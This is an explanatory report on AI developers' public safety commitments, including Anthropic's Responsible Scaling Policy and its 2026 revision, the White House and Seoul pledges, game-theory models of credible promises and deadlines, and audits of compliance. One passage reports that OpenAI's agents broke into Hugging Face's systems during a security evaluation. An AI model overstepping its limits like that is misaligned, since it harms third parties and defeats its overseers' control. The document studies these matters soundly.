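# Public safety commitments and deadlines by AI developers: credibility, pressure and the record so far

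## What AI developers promise in public and why the promises are disputed

A public safety commitment is an AI developer's public statement of what it will or will not do to keep its models from causing serious harm. The developers that matter most are those that train the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls "frontier models". They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a number of smaller companies. In the harms they describe, a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, break into computer networks at scale, or speed up AI research until nobody can supervise it. The first laws requiring developers to publish plans for such risks date from 2025, and much of what the companies have promised remains voluntary.

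Some of these statements are a single line in a press release. Others are full policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, for testing the most capable models and limiting severe risks from them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for changing the framework later. Much of the dispute over the promises concerns these provisions.

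### Four kinds of statement

People use the word "commitment" for statements that work in quite different ways.

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. The standard example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to introduce a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the policy's third version, reports that it switched these protections on in May 2025.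 If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), nobody has to accept that major risks are imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain measures.

In an announced pause, a developer says it has stopped, or is about to stop, some part of its work. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). A company can pause without having promised to. When Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, whether or not the policy requires it. Outsiders mostly have to trust that a pause is real, since they cannot inspect the data centre.

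A dated safety milestone is a safety measure that a developer publicly says it will complete by a given date. Anthropic lists its milestones in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One entry, with a target of 1 January 2027, is a system that can investigate misuse of the company's models with little or no human involvement, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Milestones are the easiest public safety statements to check, because the system either exists by the target date or doesn't. But Anthropic decides what counts as done, and it describes the entries as public goals rather than hard commitments.

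A launch date is a date for releasing a model or product, and a capability target is a date for reaching some level of ability. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are not safety promises, but they matter because the safety work has to be finished before them. A safety milestone can speed up that work, while a launch date can reduce the time available for it. A developer is ready when it has completed the tests and safeguards it described as necessary, which may not happen on schedule. If a test turns up something strange in the week before a launch, somebody has to choose between keeping the date and investigating the result.

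### From the White House to the pauses of 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents holds the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments include testing systems before release, partly with independent experts, protecting unreleased model weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. None includes a deadline or a capability at which a company would stop. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action.

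Anthropic published the first RSP a week later, on 19 September. Anthropic (2023) described it as a public commitment to a concrete framework that would evolve over time. Both the commitment and the provision for change have come up in arguments ever since. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed within days and set out the general idea for other companies to copy, with a warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

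At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed a stronger text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government, a co-host, put that promise near the top of its press release and stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had signed. The companies were to define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Each also agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in 2025. By METR's count that December, ten of the sixteen had done so.

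Laws on safety frameworks arrived in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act move in a similar direction. The duty to comply is a real change, but developers still write most of the framework, and not every voluntary promise becomes law. Anthropic's RSP, for example, stayed voluntary. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the company published a separate compliance document to meet its legal obligations.

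That left Anthropic free to rewrite it, which it did on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language, recast the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and introduced the roadmap of dated goals, along with regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's main argument was that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead.

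Six months later, companies were pausing anyway. OpenAI made its August announcement after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

### What the promises are supposed to do

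METR hoped in 2023 that adopting a responsible scaling policy (RSP) would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and respond to it. It hoped the promise would be credible, meaning that others would expect the developer to keep it and would act on that expectation. For example, a rival might make a similar promise or a government might build on it. Anthropic spoke at the time of a "race to the top", in which competition would push companies towards better safeguards.

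Companies also hope that public commitments will act as a forcing function on their own staff, which requires much less trust. A forcing function is a public goal that makes an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise put off. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original RSP idea and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a forcing function does not require an ironclad promise. He thinks it is often enough that companies would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard they have themselves linked to safety.

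Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Besides developing better filters, staff had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose innocent requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure partner companies ran the same filters. Much of this work fell to busy people in different departments who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without something very much like the RSP, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

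This is one insider's testimony about a project he helped to design, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. Still, the account is specific, and the mechanism it describes is common in large organisations. It bears on whether promises get safety work done, but it doesn't establish that the company would stop when stopping would hurt it.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

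Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave people who distrust such promises several grounds for complaint. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, one commenter objected that Anthropic had never committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". A commenter also recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the RSP as binding the company to a mast. Another complaint was that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

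Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treated the episode as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous. In a companion piece, he observed that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for its decisions but also decides what counts as a good argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said he had never trusted the policy and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the first piece on LessWrong reasonably asked where he had called it that in advance.

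Karnofsky replies that he always expected large revisions and that the policy had long contained an escape clause. Such a clause is a written condition under which a developer may set its commitment aside, usually because a rival is not bound by a similar one. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund mostly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. But they think it gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The record supports them on this, since Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

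### Promises that bend judgement

Another complaint is that strict promises can make a company worse at recognizing danger. They can create distorting pressure, which is pressure to declare a condition met or a danger absent in order to avoid the consequences of an honest finding. Karnofsky says that at Anthropic he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capability in question or that the safeguards were on track. Under the old RSP, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to stop or slow down, because he saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards in time. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

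Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The same tests cannot establish that the risk is high. When the evidence is this ambiguous, a rule that is hard to follow puts pressure on whoever has to judge the risk. Karnofsky proposes setting ambitious but achievable goals. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record.

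He has an obvious interest in this argument, since it justifies a change he spent a year pushing for. Williams and Freund, who are outside the company, raise the related concern that a developer that wants to use an escape clause has a reason to argue that its own model adds little risk even when it adds a lot. The pressure therefore remains when commitments are flexible, though it may shift to the question of how much risk a model adds.

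### One late evaluation, and what would settle the matter

A small episode from the RSP's first year shows how hard it can be to choose between these accounts. The policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months, and one round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024, said the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Supporters can say that a public rule led the company to audit itself and admit a trivial lapse, while critics can say that it missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed between tests. If Anthropic is right that the tests were better, meeting the deadline would have left it knowing less about its models.

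Three days is too short to show which account is right, but the accounts make different predictions about what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. If promises really constrain developers, they will keep them even when that means delaying a product or losing customers. The ASL-3 protections are only modest evidence of this, because Anthropic says it could put them in place at reasonable cost. If promises are mostly words, developers will keep the easy ones and rewrite the others around the time they start to restrict what developers can do. The timing of version 3.0 is consistent with this, because according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. If rigid promises and dates distort judgement, developers will declare too early that thresholds are uncrossed or safeguards are finished, and later evidence will contradict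 them.

Targets within a single policy can have different effects. According to Karnofsky, the jailbreak target led to a great deal of work. The ASL-3 security target had more mixed effects, partly because some staff considered it fairly easy to meet while others thought the company could not meet it in time. The even higher targets, he says, mainly produced pressure. It is more useful to ask which promises hold, and under what conditions, than whether promises work in general.

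Whether a developer has kept a promise will be easier to tell in some cases than in others. If it rewrites the promise, anyone can usually compare the old and new versions. If it keeps a difficult promise, a product may come out late. But if it declares a condition met too early, its documents look the same as if it had complied, and outsiders would probably need a whistleblower, an independent test or an accident to find out that it hadn't.

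## What theory says about promises and deadlines

Economists and scholars of international relations have long studied when to believe a promise. In the usual case, one party knows something that another doesn't, gains from being believed, and can say anything it likes. These researchers have modeled when the listener should believe the speaker and what the speaker can do to become more credible. They mostly had wars, wages and building contracts in mind, so some of their results apply to AI developers better than others.

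### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard account. In its model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

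A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the developer wants them 0.1 less strict. Exact reports can't last, because the developer would understate every figure and the regulator would learn to correct for it. But two vague messages can last if the developer says "low" whenever the danger is below 0.7 and "high" otherwise, and the regulator sets safeguards at the average of the matching range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer would like safeguards of 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by moving the cutoff. The regulator learns something, but "low" covers 70% of cases, including some fairly dangerous ones. If the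 developer wanted safeguards 0.25 less strict, even these vague messages would carry no information.

How much a listener can learn therefore depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. A speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, but if their interests are directly opposed, the speaker's messages tell the listener nothing. AI developers and the public are somewhere in between, because neither wants a catastrophe but the developer bears most of the commercial cost of a delay.

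Much the same reasoning applies to promises, though they concern future conduct rather than hidden facts. If a careful developer and a careless one would both gain by promising to stop, both will promise, and nobody can tell them apart. One solution is to make statements checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender may stay silent but can't lie, and places most real communication between these extremes. An outside test of an AI model moves its developer's safety claims closer to the extreme where lying is impossible.

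### Tying hands and sinking costs

The other solution is for the speaker to put something at stake. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state can make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares hand-tying with a second method, sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise and will suffer at home if they don't follow through. Fearon calls that loss an audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, that they can't recover whatever they do next.

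Hand-tying burdens senders little if they keep their word, and it gives them a new reason to keep it. A sunk cost shows that senders care, but the money is gone whether or not they keep their word. A company that builds an expensive testing laboratory has shown some seriousness about safety, but the laboratory gives it no extra reason to delay a launch.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. Bluffers would copy any convincing signal that was easy to send, so a convincing signal has to involve a bigger sacrifice than a bluffer would make. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this raises the risk of war, because a leader who would lose too much by backing down may have to fight. Fearon found it puzzling that real crises don't always follow the logic that rules out bluffing. Part of the explanation may be that real signals combine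 the two methods. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* models troop mobilisation as doing both, and bluffing becomes possible again. An AI developer's pause also does both, because it uses up training time immediately and creates an expectation that the developer would pause again.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested how people respond to such signals in experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read about a country threatening war over territory. Quek varied the type of cost attached to the threat and set the size of that cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For tied hands and sunk costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more believable. If the same holds for AI companies, a promise that would bring a week of bad press if broken earns little more trust than one that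 could be broken without consequence.

But the participants knew the exact cost, whereas people judging a real company have to guess it. Historical evidence is even less encouraging. Quek notes that Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

### Costly signals from AI developers

Quek also argued that there are four methods rather than two, depending on when the sender takes a loss and whether the loss depends on what it does next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

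| Method | When the sender pays | CSET's example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

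CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but doesn't really fit sunk costs. This matters for AI companies because they have already spent the money on much of what they can point to, such as safety teams and laboratories.

The report's main example of a company paying for credibility is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. The report treats the lost revenue as an instalment cost and concludes that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up or how ready Claude was for sale.

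Reducible costs may be useful to developers, since Quek's experiments found that even a small reducible cost made a threat more believable. A developer that builds the safeguards for a dangerous capability before any of its models has that capability pays early for something it would otherwise have to pay for later. Its promise is then cheaper to keep, and outsiders have more reason to expect the developer to keep it.

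CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. Their audiences also differ. A leader who backs down answers to voters, while a company answers to employees, customers and investors, some of whom may want it to break the promise. An investor who thinks a pause would hand the market to a rival is unlikely to punish the company for abandoning it. The threat of an outcry therefore helps hold a company to its promise only if the angry people have some way to hurt it.

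### When a promise is worth keeping

Even a powerful audience has less influence over a developer that expects the race to end soon. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this works.

Suppose a developer has promised to stop if its model turns out to be dangerous, and the model does. Stopping costs the developer c, once. As long as people trust it, it gains v in every later period, perhaps from loyal customers or easier hiring. It values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, partly because the race may be over by then. If it breaks the promise, outsiders find out with probability p and never trust it again. Future trust is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). The developer keeps the promise if:

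c ≤ pδv/(1 − δ)

With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 90. If outsiders are certain to notice a breach, the developer will give up as much as 90 to keep its promise. If they have only a 50% chance of noticing, it will give up at most 45. A developer that would lose 60 by pausing as promised will therefore pause in the first case but not in the second, although it is equally honest in both.

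A shorter race weakens the incentive to keep a promise even more. Suppose δ reflects only the chance that the race continues for another period. Then δ = 0.9 means a race with an expected length of ten periods, and δ = 0.8 means five. Halving the expected length cuts the limit from 90 to 40, so the developer won't accept the cost of 60 even if everyone is watching. At δ = 0.5 the limit is 10. This is worrying because developers may have the least to gain from future trust near the end of a race, when their models are most capable and they have the most to lose by stopping. We can learn little about how they will act then from a good record of keeping easy promises early in the race.

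The formula also assumes that people never forgive a broken promise. If they start trusting the developer again after five periods, the limit in the first case falls from 90 to about 37, and here too the developer breaks its promise.

A developer can also rewrite its promise instead of openly breaking it. Suppose people notice the change but accept part of the explanation, so the developer loses only a third as much trust, 30 instead of 90. A developer that would lose 60 by pausing would then rewrite its promise, though it would not openly break it. Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) fits this pattern, but it would also fit a sincere change of mind.

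### When a date encourages a false finish

A deadline also gives a developer the option of falsely saying that it has finished. If a promised safeguard isn't ready, the developer can delay and lose d, or declare it ready and risk exposure. If q is the chance of exposure and h is what the developer would lose if exposed, a false declaration has an expected loss of q × h. These quantities are invented too.

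Let h = 100 and q = 0.2, so that a false declaration carries an expected loss of 20. Before the developer has announced a date, the loss from delaying, d, is only 5, so it delays. Once it has announced the date publicly, missing it would be embarrassing, and d rises to 30. Since 30 is more than 20, the developer now makes the false declaration. If an independent body checks the work and raises q to 0.6, the expected loss from a false declaration rises to 60 and the developer delays again. With h = 100 and d = 30, the developer delays only if the chance of exposure is above 30%.

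The announcement may still do some good, because people work harder when they have a public date to meet. Suppose that without a public date, the developer finishes on time in 40% of cases and admits to a delay in the rest, while with one, it finishes on time in 70% of cases and falsely claims to have finished in the other 30%. More safeguards are in place with the public date, but outsiders see a perfect record and can't tell which claims are false. Independent checking keeps the extra effort and turns the false claims into visible delays.

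The comparison with foreign policy is limited because it is much harder to see whether a safety test was thorough than whether a country has gone to war. A leader who has promised to fight can't easily pretend to have done it. Raising the audience cost of a missed date gives a developer a stronger reason to do the safety work, but also to fake it, so checking matters more for a dated safety promise than for a threat of war.

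The loss h includes only what the developer itself would lose from exposure. Harm to everyone else enters h only through fines, lawsuits or lost business. If a weak safeguard contributes to an accident and nobody traces the connection, the developer may lose very little.

### What a deadline doesn't measure

A deadline can also lower the quality of the work without anyone deciding to lie. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some tasks. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would concentrate on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this could happen even if the test is accurate, because time spent on one task isn't available for the other.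 In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

The trade-off is visible in the mathematics. In their teaching example, the best reward for the measured task is positive only if this quantity is positive:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra unmeasured work rises as more of it is done. With invented values of 10 for B₁, 15 for B₂ and 0.8 for C₁₂/C₂₂, the result is −2, so rewarding the measured task at all would do harm, even though that task is valuable. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher. A deadline for a misuse filter could work this way if building the filter also teaches staff how people misuse the model.

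Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss deadlines. Builders often finish home renovations late, which can be miserable for the homeowner, yet few renovation contracts include a bonus or penalty for timing, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner can't easily measure care or attention to detail. They prove that if such unmeasured attention is essential to the job, and the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, then paying for speed makes the builder put all their effort into speed. They acknowledge that timing clauses may also be rare in renovation contracts because homeowners keep changing the design, which would make such clauses useless.

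The analogy with AI is imperfect because a developer usually sets its own dates and nobody pays it a bonus for meeting them. But outsiders give credit for what they can see, and a date is much easier to see than the quality of a safety investigation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies, which are to measure quality as well, as commercial builders' customers do, and to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For an AI developer, the second remedy would mean that the team responsible for launching a model on time should not also decide whether it is safe enough to launch.

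### Where the pressure lands

Each kind of promise has a weak point, usually the judgement that would trigger an expensive step.

An if-then commitment puts pressure on the assessment of whether a model is dangerous, as in Karnofsky's account of Anthropic. A developer can technically keep the promise by continuing to find that no model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders would therefore need to check the finding that a model doesn't need safeguards, because a check on whether the safeguards work would come too late.

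Setting a date for a safety milestone creates pressure to loosen the definition of "done". Anthropic's planned system for investigating misuse, for example, is supposed to work with little or no human involvement. As the date approaches, a team that is behind could decide that an employee approving every case counts as little involvement, or that covering one product is enough. The obvious defence is to write down a test for completion well before the date, when nobody yet knows which definition will be convenient.

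A launch date mainly limits the time for testing. Some tests can't start until the model is finished, so if training runs late and the date doesn't change, less time is left for them. The company may still run every test on its list, but in a hurry. Drug regulators who must decide on a medicine by a fixed date face a similar problem. A minimum testing period that starts when the final model is ready would protect against rushed testing better than a longer list of tests.

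Because of these differences, an outsider who checks the wrong thing may miss a problem. A developer could have excellent safeguards but a biased assessment of danger, or an honest assessment but a safeguard it has mostly not implemented.

### Voluntary commitments in a race

The examples so far involve a single developer, but much of the difficulty of keeping a promise comes from rivals. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers. In every round, each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and is slower, and in most runs unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that has ignored safety may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

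With a 60% risk of disaster and the paper's other settings, two safe developers each earn about 51 per round. If one switches to unsafe work, it can expect about 61, after allowing for the risk of disaster, while the other gets almost nothing. If both switch, each can expect about 31. Both are therefore better off if they both stay safe than if they both switch, but each has an incentive to switch.

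At this speed advantage, the conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, each developer is better off being cautious. Below it, developers are better off even as a group if they work unsafely, so Han and colleagues count unsafe work there as desirable innovation. They argue that punishing all unsafe work would suppress too much of this innovation, and that a regulator may not know the risk early enough to punish more selectively.

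Their alternative is for two developers to agree voluntarily, before the race, to work safely. The agreement applies only if both accept. If one accepts and then cheats, the other can slow it down, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. In another version, an outside institution slows the cheater. A developer that refuses the agreement can work unsafely without punishment.

Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well. When the risk was low, most refused the agreement and worked unsafely. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to accept the agreement, keep it if the other developer also accepted, and punish developers that broke it. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without any agreement. The agreements reduced unsafe work only where it harmed the group. Institutional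 punishment gave similar results.

The successful strategy in the conflict range includes something very like an escape clause. A developer that follows it works safely with a partner that has made the same promise and unsafely with any other, so a rival can't gain an advantage by refusing to sign. In this model, a conditional promise survives competition better than an unconditional one would, although people often see escape clauses as proof that a company isn't serious.

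The result depends heavily on punishment, however. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed the agreement and cheated anyway. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could be an effective punishment, but this is an audience cost, so it again matters who can impose it. They also suggest using legal contracts to enforce the agreements, which they describe as binding. Developers may refuse to sign, but they are not free to ignore an agreement they have signed. Most of the AI industry's early safety pledges were also voluntary but much less binding, since a company could change its pledge alone.

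The model leaves out much of what makes AI promises difficult. Developers can see whether a partner worked safely, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous test or argue about whether a safeguard is finished. They race in pairs, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more competitors. In the model, a disaster takes away the reckless developer's winnings but does not harm the public. Including that harm would make unsafe work worse for society at levels of risk where it is now the better choice in the model, without making it any less attractive to the developers. The simulated developers also learn good strategies over many races by copying successful ones, whereas a real race to build the most powerful AI might happen only once.

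## How many voluntary commitments companies have kept

In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, each developer can see whether its partner worked safely. Outsiders checking a real AI company's promises mostly have to rely on what the company publishes about itself. Several groups have checked many companies this way, and their results give a rough idea of which ones have kept their promises.

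### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The three-page text does not define what counts as keeping a commitment, so the researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the text. For example, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

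A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. A company trying in good faith to keep the promises would also have had difficulty interpreting them.

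The average score was 52% according to the journal's abstract and 53% according to the results section. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators.

The companies did worst on the promise to protect unreleased model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from insiders. These scores are worrying because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. But as Wang and colleagues point out, some companies on the list hardly develop models of their own, so their zeros may mean little. Others may have good reasons not to disclose their security practices.

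The best result is misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The four indicators for this promise were worth 13 percentage points of a company's total score, which is as much as Apple scored overall. Apple makes such models and got no points for any of the four.

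Counting every indicator equally also gives commitments with more indicators a larger share of the score. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so a company could publish nothing about protecting its model weights and still score 90%. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its commitments.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined that September. The first group had slightly more time, but both had over fifteen months, and Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely to exist because the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Signing early doesn't seem to have mattered much by itself, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six early signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum,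 an industry association for frontier AI safety, and they averaged 74%. They include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to test their models thoroughly and report the results.

### Silence and hidden breaches

All these figures measure disclosure, but only the promise about public reporting committed the companies to publish evidence of what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets a zero, while one that describes a good policy and ignores it gets full marks. A leak revealing this wouldn't lower its score, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They wanted to be fair by letting each company control its own score through what it publishes, but this makes the scores less informative about conduct.

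The researchers also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions undercut it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption keeps anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

In other cases the researchers were stricter than the companies. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws, but it hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems, so they gave it no point. Because the scoring could err in either direction, the true share of promises kept could be well above or well below half.

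Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done and heard back from six. Its reporter found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding people who report flaws. The agreement is only weak confirmation because the companies supplied the evidence both times.

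Another audit of disclosure, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ranks the companies differently. Among the six developers it scored every year from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI fell from second place to sixth and Meta from first to fifth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. The two audits' rankings needn't match, because the index covers matters that the White House commitments don't, such as training data. But OpenAI led the audit of those commitments, which used documents from before 2025, and came last of these six in the index a year later, so a company's high score for openness may not last.

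### The Seoul deadline

The White House promises had no deadline, so it was never clear that a company had failed to keep them. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories' frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories and their documents, shows which of them had done so. This was the status of the sixteen original signatories in early 2025.

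| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft framework only | xAI |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the deadline can have prompted at most seven new ones. One of the seven was xAI's draft, which the company planned to finish by a later date. Most of the seven appeared at the last moment. Meta published its framework in the week before the summit, while Google DeepMind was revising its own. METR lists G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI after Meta, apparently in order of publication.

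Six companies are unlikely to have finished their first frameworks at about the same time by chance, so the timing is fairly good evidence that the deadline pushed them to publish. Some may have been writing one anyway and hurried to finish, but even then the public got to read it sooner because of the deadline.

Nvidia, the coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments on 7 February, even though the summit deadline was only three days away, according to MLex (2025). Magic had a framework by early 2025 and Nvidia published one later that year. MiniMax and 01.AI still had none in December.

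The pressure seems to have faded after the deadline passed. By December 2025, xAI had replaced its draft with a full framework, but according to METR, the six original signatories that had no framework in February still had none. Once a company has missed a deadline, it can no longer avoid the embarrassment of missing it, so it has little reason to hurry unless someone keeps raising the matter or sets a new date.

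### Documents and good documents

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded what the companies had produced. The best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Six companies got an F, the same number as the original signatories without a framework for severe risks. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil at least one part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. If the six Fs went to the companies without a framework, four of the ten that published one also fell short.

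The group credited many of the frameworks with addressing serious dangers that experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. But it judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

The letter grades are one advocacy group's opinion, and another group might well have graded differently. The complaint about thresholds is more important, because nobody can check the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold without knowing what the thresholds are.

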